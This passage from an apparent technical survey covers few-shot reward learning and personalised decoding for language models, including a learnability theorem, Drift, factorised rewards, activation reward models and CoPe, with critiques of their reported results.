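| Reward | Accepted refund reply | Accepted delivery reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always formal | Formal | Formal |
| Always casual | Casual | Casual |
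| Formal about refunds only | Formal | Casual |
| Formal about deliveries only | Casual | Formal |

Every combination of winners appears in the table, so the rewards "shatter" the two pairs, in Hanneke and colleagues' terminology. In general, a set of rewards shatters $d$ pairs if, for each of the $2^d$ ways of choosing one winner per pair, some reward accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the largest such $d$, which is two here. If only the "always" rewards were possible, one labelled refund reply would also determine the winner of the delivery pair, and the dimension would be one. A set of 1,024 rewards has dimension at most ten, because shattering eleven pairs requires 2,048 rewards.

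The main theorem is that a set of rewards is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. The dimension would be infinite if the shop could prefer either style on each of infinitely many topics, with no pattern. The program would then have to guess the shop's preference on any new topic, because labels on old topics would not help predict it.

The dimension measures how much the program must learn to choose a good draft, which can be much less than the whole reward. Suppose every possible manager accepts polite refusals, but store credit is acceptable on some questions and not on others, with no pattern. The program could not learn when store credit is acceptable from any amount of data. But it can return a polite refusal whenever the drafts include one. If the drafts offer only store credit and at least one is good, store credit must be acceptable for that question. The dimension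 is therefore zero, and the program needs no examples.

The usual method of fitting a reward and then searching for a high score can fail on the same problem. A yes-or-no reward that accepts store credit on all new questions fits the old labels perfectly but leads to bad choices. In another example from the paper, restated here with refunds, each question has its own hidden maximum, and any smaller refund is also acceptable. The model drafts the maximum and the next larger amount equally often. A yes-or-no reward fitted beforehand can't locate the limit for a new question, so with many possible amounts, choosing by that reward gives the wrong answer about half the time. Taking the smaller refund always works. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether graded rewards avoid this difficulty in general. A graded reward would avoid it here if the score fell as the refund grew.

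Their own method learns to compare:

1. From each labelled prompt, the program takes a random pair of answers and keeps it if exactly one of them was accepted.
2. It trains a comparator to pick the accepted answer.
3. For a new prompt, it drafts $k$ answers, compares every pair, and returns the answer with the most wins.

If the comparator is right about every mixed pair, the winner is always acceptable. With $B$ bad drafts, each good draft beats all of them and has at least $B$ wins. A bad draft loses to every good one, so it can beat only the other $B - 1$ bad drafts.

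The drafts must include a good answer for this to work. If the reference model writes one with probability at least $p$ and the program may fail on a share $f$ of prompts, it is enough to draw

$$k \ge \frac{1}{p}\log\frac{2}{f}$$

drafts. This keeps the chance of having no good draft, $(1-p)^k$, below $f/2$ and leaves the other half of the allowance for the comparator's mistakes. For $p = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, the program needs 15 drafts. If good answers are ten times rarer, it needs 150, however well it has learned the reward.

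The guarantee for training is much weaker. The number of labelled prompts the proof requires grows roughly as $k^2 d/f$, which is over 20,000 for 15 drafts and dimension ten, before constants and logarithmic factors. The true requirement may be far lower. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning from $m$ labelled prompts can fail when the dimension exceeds $4mk^2$, but with 15 drafts that threshold is 900 even for a single labelled prompt. The theorem therefore shows which rewards a program can learn from some finite number of examples, but not that a few are enough.

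It also assumes that the true reward belongs to the set, that the labels are correct, and that new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones. Real preferences are often graded, and developers usually collect a comparison of two answers rather than labels for fifteen. Hanneke and colleagues conjecture that the same dimension also determines whether learning is possible with one labelled answer per prompt, and they list graded rewards with pairwise preferences as an open problem.

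## Experiments that fit a reward from a few examples

According to the counting argument in the previous section, a developer with ten comparisons can choose among rewards that a model already represents but can't build a new one. Most of the experiments work within this limit by fixing most of the reward in advance and using the examples to set a few weights or to show a model what to look for. The fixed part can come from prompts the developer writes, other people's choices, or the model's own ability to judge text. Another option, which takes more compute, is to fine-tune a copy of the model on each person's writing.

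### Weights on qualities that prompts describe

The contrast between a warm prompt and a curt one gives a reward for a single quality. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, start with 41 such qualities and let a person's choices decide how much each one counts:

1. The developer writes a neutral prompt, such as "You are an AI assistant", and a variant for each quality, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant".
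2. For every pair of answers that the person has compared, a small language model computes each answer's log-ratio between each variant and the neutral prompt.
3. For each quality, the program subtracts the rejected answer's log-ratio from the preferred answer's, and adds up these differences over all pairs.
4. It rescales the totals so that their squares add up to one. The results are the weights $p_i$.
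5. While a larger model writes, the program adds the weighted contrasts to its logits.

If $h_i$ and $h_0$ are the small model's logits under variant $i$ and the neutral prompt, the new logits are

$$h_{\text{LLM}} + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i p_i\,(h_i - h_0).$$

Decoding uses only the seven qualities with the largest weights, positive or negative. The two models must split text into tokens the same way.

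Suppose the shop's manager compares three pairs of replies. The preferred and rejected replies differ by 2, 1 and 3 on the "warm" log-ratio, and by −1, 1 and −3 on the "brief" one. The totals are 6 and −3, and scaling them to unit length gives weights of 0.89 and −0.45. At $\beta = 0.5$, if the warm prompt makes a token 1.5 times as likely and the brief prompt makes it 20% less likely, the token's probability is multiplied by about 2.5 before renormalization.

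The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model and replaces the predicted probability of each choice with the weighted difference used to compute it. This is harmless for a single pair, because the probability rises with the difference, but with several pairs, one very large difference can outweigh many others. The rescaling also discards information about how consistent the choices were. A manager who chose at random would get weights with the same overall size as one who always preferred warmth, so the developer has to set the strength separately.

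Choosing the largest of 41 weights also adds some noise. If the qualities were independent and the manager had no preferences, the largest average difference would still typically be about 2.4 standard errors from zero, or a third of a standard deviation with 50 comparisons.

Some of the weights look meaningful. For example, one person had said they used language models only to learn a language, and their choices favoured "concise" and disfavoured "old-fashioned", "exclamatory" and "proverb".

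Kim and colleagues report 70% accuracy at predicting new choices from 50 examples, and say that the method beats a reward model trained on 500. The two results come from different data, and the 70% is for one person in PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences with about 20 comparisons per person. Even a very active participant probably has few comparisons left for testing, and with 50 test comparisons the standard error would be 6.5 percentage points.

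The comparison with 500 examples comes from Perspective, a synthetic dataset in which GPT-4 made choices on behalf of invented personas. On this dataset, reward models trained on fewer than 500 examples stayed below 60%, while those trained on the full data, an average of 7,645 examples per persona, reached about 80% or more. Drift improved sharply up to 100 examples and then levelled off. On data from six PRISM participants with more than 50 comparisons each, ordinary reward models were close to chance with up to 40 examples, and Drift did clearly better.

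To test generation, Kim and colleagues fitted each method to 100 examples from Perspective. The table shows how often a GPT judge preferred each method's answer to the unguided model's.

| | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 45% | 46% |
| ARGS | 50% | 51% |
| DPO | 52% | 51% |
| Best-of-10 | 54% | 53% |
| Drift | 63% | 63% |

PPO, ARGS and best-of-10 all used a reward model trained on the same 100 examples, which is too few for such a model. Best-of-10 with Drift's own score would have been a more informative comparison, because it would separate the quality of the fitted reward from the effect of adding it token by token. The personas may also favor Drift, since a persona described in words is easier to capture with descriptive prompts. Consistent with this concern, accuracy fell somewhat faster on real people than on personas when the number of qualities was reduced.

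The preprint claimed that Drift significantly outperforms standard reward training. In the published version, Kim and colleagues claim only comparable performance.

### Weights on qualities learned from other people

A developer can avoid guessing which qualities matter by learning them from people who have already made many choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base rewards:

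$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, \phi_j(x, y).$$

The base rewards $\phi_j$ are the outputs of a neural network, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to $\phi_j$. Training fits both to the choices of many people, using the Bradley–Terry model. The fit has no unique solution, since doubling a base reward and halving everyone's weight on it leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A penalty on large weights controls the scale, and a matrix factorisation of the observed choices provides a stable starting point.

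For a new person, the program keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the weights, using logistic regression on the differences within each pair. Unlike Drift's rescaling, this gives small weights when the person's choices are inconsistent.

The program also chooses which pairs to show. It keeps a matrix $H$ that records how much the answers so far have revealed about each combination of weights, and looks for a pair with a large $\phi^\top H^{-1} \phi$, where $\phi$ is the difference in base rewards between the two items. Suppose there are two base rewards, warmth and brevity, and the manager has answered four questions about warmth. If both entries start at 1 and each answer adds 0.25 to the warmth entry, the entries are now 2 and 1. Another question about warmth has a value of 0.5 and one about brevity a value of 1, so the program chooses a question about brevity. With this strategy,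 15 answers were as useful as more than 40 to randomly chosen questions.

The fitted reward can guide any decoder that accepts a weighted sum of rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues applied best-of-$N$ to a ChatGPT model and used a value-based decoder with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The experiments tested new people on new prompts, but most of the people were simulated. In one dataset, language models simulated 84 users, each with two traits such as a liking for short answers. The other dataset added simulated judgements to PRISM, because the method requires several people to judge the same answers and PRISM participants had not done so. With fewer than ten judgements from a new user, the fitted reward ranked unseen answers 10–15% better than a single reward model for everyone. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many judgements to do equally well. Using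 more than about six base rewards brought little improvement.

A study with 28 volunteers is the best evidence that the approach works for real people. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers to set the weights, then 15 more pairs that each contained GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version. The volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the 420 comparisons were independent, so the benefit probably varied considerably between people.

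The study had no control in which volunteers saw answers fitted to someone else, so part of the 67% could come from changes that almost everyone likes, such as more detail.

*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) adapts to a new person by keeping several candidate rewards and changing the weight on each. The simplest way to do this is Bayes' rule. Suppose the manager makes three comparisons, and three equally plausible rewards assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to the manager's choice each time. Multiplying each reward's three probabilities together and rescaling the results gives weights of about 79%, 19% and 1%. A decoder can then use the weighted average of the rewards' scores. This works only if at least one reward is close to what the manager wants.

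*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses neural processes, which are networks trained on many small datasets to turn a new set of examples directly into a prediction rule. Adapting to a new person then takes a pass through the network instead of a separate fit. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also builds individual rewards from shared features, and *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses factorised models to rank answers at run time.

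### Turning judged examples into a scorer

A language model can often tell which of two answers is better if someone asks it. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses examples to improve this judgement by changing the model's activations. The changes apply to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another:

1. The developer puts each example in the form of a question, such as "Does this response meet the criterion?", together with the correct answer.
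2. The program runs the model on the examples and averages each head's output at the last token of the question.
3. It searches for a useful subset of heads. Every head has a probability of being included, and over 600 steps the REINFORCE algorithm raises the probabilities of heads whose inclusion leads to correct judgements.
4. To score a new answer, the program asks the same question, inserts the stored averages at the chosen heads, and reads off the probability of "Yes".

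The search for heads is a form of training, but it doesn't change the model's weights. A decoder could use the score to choose among drafts in best-of-$N$, but the main experiments tested only whether the score ranks pairs of answers correctly.

The experiments used two seven-billion-parameter models that handle text and images. The table compares the method with asking the same model to pick the better answer directly. The last three columns show results on a new benchmark, PreferenceHack, for which GPT-4o-mini rewrote wrong answers to make them longer, more structured or more positive.

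| Percentage correct | RewardBench, LLaVA | RewardBench, Qwen | Longer wrong answers, Qwen | Structured wrong answers, Qwen | Positive wrong answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no examples | 57.9 | 72.0 | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 |
| Direct question, 8 examples in the prompt | 50.7 | 74.6 | 8.7 | 47.4 | 87.3 |
| Activation reward model | 68.8 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 |

Without examples, GPT-4o scored 87.6% on RewardBench. On a version of the benchmark that includes images, the activation method raised Qwen's accuracy from 66.9% to 69.3%, compared with 55.4% for GPT-4o.

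The examples seem to help mainly by getting the model to use an ability it already has. Without steering, Qwen's "Yes" probability ranked RewardBench pairs correctly 50.1% of the time, about chance, but the model got 72.0% when asked to choose between the two answers. Most of the improvement from steering therefore makes up for a poor way of asking. The number of examples also mattered little. Accuracy with steering was 76.1% with 12 examples, 76.0% with 40 and 77.2% with 130. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 130 examples gave 73.6%.

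The result on longer wrong answers is less impressive than it looks. Without examples, the model chose the wrong answer 98.6% of the time, so reversing every choice would give 98.6% accuracy. A developer would need only a few examples to notice this. The method did worse than this simple reversal, even with 80 examples that had the same kind of flaw as the test pairs. Such a scorer would also be risky to use elsewhere, because it may have learned to prefer short answers rather than correct ones.

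### Learning from a person's own writing

Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, present CoPe, which learns from texts that a person has written. It changes a small set of added weights for each person before decoding begins:

1. The developer fine-tunes a model on a task, such as writing headlines, using other people's texts.
2. A copy of this model receives further fine-tuning on one person's texts.
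3. For each of that person's texts, the task model writes three alternatives, and the program keeps the one with the lowest log-ratio between the personal model and the task model.
4. DPO trains the personal model to prefer the person's own text to this alternative.
5. During decoding, the program picks the plausible token with the highest $\log \pi_{\text{user}} - \alpha \log \pi_{\text{task}}$, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.3.

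The last step uses the same rule that *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* applied to a model before and after DPO. After the second step, the log-ratio mostly measures how strongly a text suggests that this person wrote it. Bu and colleagues argue that the log-ratio is a valid reward because training only a few added weights keeps the personal model close to the original, but every distribution has an implicit reward, whether or not it is close to the original.

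The tests covered five writing tasks and the 100 people with the longest histories. The metric was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the text the person actually wrote. On average, CoPe scored 10.6% higher than the task model and 5.7% higher than ordinary fine-tuning on each person's texts.

Ordinary personal fine-tuning scored 0.218 on abstracts of scientific papers. Adding the contrast raised this to 0.232, adding DPO instead raised it to 0.230, and adding both raised it to 0.239. In a test on headlines, contrasting with the original, untuned model gave the worst results. A mismatched reference model similarly harmed alignment-aware decoding.

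Overlap between generated text and a person's own writing is evidence of imitation, but that person might prefer a better text to one in their own style. The study also provides little evidence about people with only a few texts, because it chose those with the most.

### Whether fitting beats putting the examples in the prompt

The simplest alternative to all these methods is to paste the examples into the prompt and have the model infer what they have in common. This needs no list of qualities, no data from other people and no fitting. It can also convey preferences that a weighted sum can't, such as a formal tone for refunds but not for deliveries.

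With a fitted reward, the developer can inspect the weights, adjust the strength, and check the predictions against comparisons held out from the fit. The examples also don't take up space in every prompt.

None of the main experiments compared a language model given a person's examples in its prompt with the same model guided by a reward fitted to those examples. Activation reward models come closest, but they score text rather than write it. On RewardBench, steering Qwen with 12 examples got 76.1%, while putting eight examples in its prompt got 74.6%. The difference in the number of examples probably matters little, but a lead of 1.5 points on one model doesn't settle the question. Steering had a much larger lead with LLaVA, partly because adding examples to the prompt made that model worse. The PreferenceHack comparison is less even, because steering used 80 examples and the prompt had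 eight.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared their factorised reward with variational preference learning (VPL), in which a network reads a person's choices and passes a summary to the reward model. This resembles learning from examples in a prompt, except that the network is trained specifically to do it. VPL scored 78% with five answers and 80% with both ten and 20, while the factorised reward scored 77%, 83% and 85%. It is unclear whether these figures measure ranking or win rates, because the paper's text and the table's caption differ. With five answers, reading the examples worked about as well as fitting weights to them, but fitting weights improved more as answers were added.

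Shenfeld and colleagues also tested prompts in which PRISM participants described what they wanted. Answers written with these prompts beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the method fitted to five choices and 80.2% for the method fitted to ten. This supports the claim by Kim and colleagues that people find it hard to state their preferences. But a prompt containing the same five choices is still the more relevant comparison, because it wouldn't require people to state their preferences.

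CoPe's experiments included a baseline that retrieved relevant texts from a person's history and added them to the prompt. However, this baseline used the original model, while CoPe used one already tuned for the task. For headlines, task tuning alone raised ROUGE-L from 0.105 to 0.179 without any personal data. It is therefore fairer to compare each method with the model it started from.

| Gain in ROUGE-L | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing | Headlines | Paper titles |
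|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past texts in the prompt, original model | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| CoPe, task-tuned model | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

CoPe gained more on the three longer kinds of text, and the prompt gained more on headlines and titles. Some of the prompt's gain probably comes from showing an untuned model what a headline looks like, which a task-tuned model has already learned. So even from this comparison, we can't tell which method learns more about the person.

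One argument for conditioning when people have little history is that a model can combine one or two texts with what it knows about similar people, while a separate fit has almost no data to use. *Reasoning-Based Personalized Generation for Users with Sparse Data* (Ni, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach by enriching the context that the model receives. Shared base rewards also address this problem by borrowing information from other people.

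Steering can be combined with examples in the prompt. Context Steering, for example, can adjust how much a person's past texts count without fitting a reward. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of examples and steering vectors on a trait add up, so a fitted reward might also help a model that already has the examples in its prompt.

The table compares the four methods with detailed results. PoEM needed more scored answers than most of them.

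| Method | Examples used | Fixed in advance | Main comparisons | New at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 50–100 choices per person | 41 qualities described in prompts | Reward models and training on the same choices | New pairs from the same person |
| Factorised reward | 5–20 choices per person | Base rewards learned from other people | One reward for everyone, VPL, self-written prompts | New people and new prompts |
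| Activation reward model | 12–130 judged answers | The model's ability to judge text | The same model with 0 or 8 examples in the prompt | New pairs of the same kind |
| CoPe | The texts of people with long histories | A model tuned for the task | Task tuning, personal fine-tuning, past texts in the prompt | New texts for the same task |

Only the factorised reward was tested on people and prompts that were both absent from the training of its base rewards, and the new prompts came from the same collection as the old ones. None of these experiments deliberately used different topics for fitting and testing, so they don't show whether a reward fitted to replies about shoes would also work for replies about deliveries.
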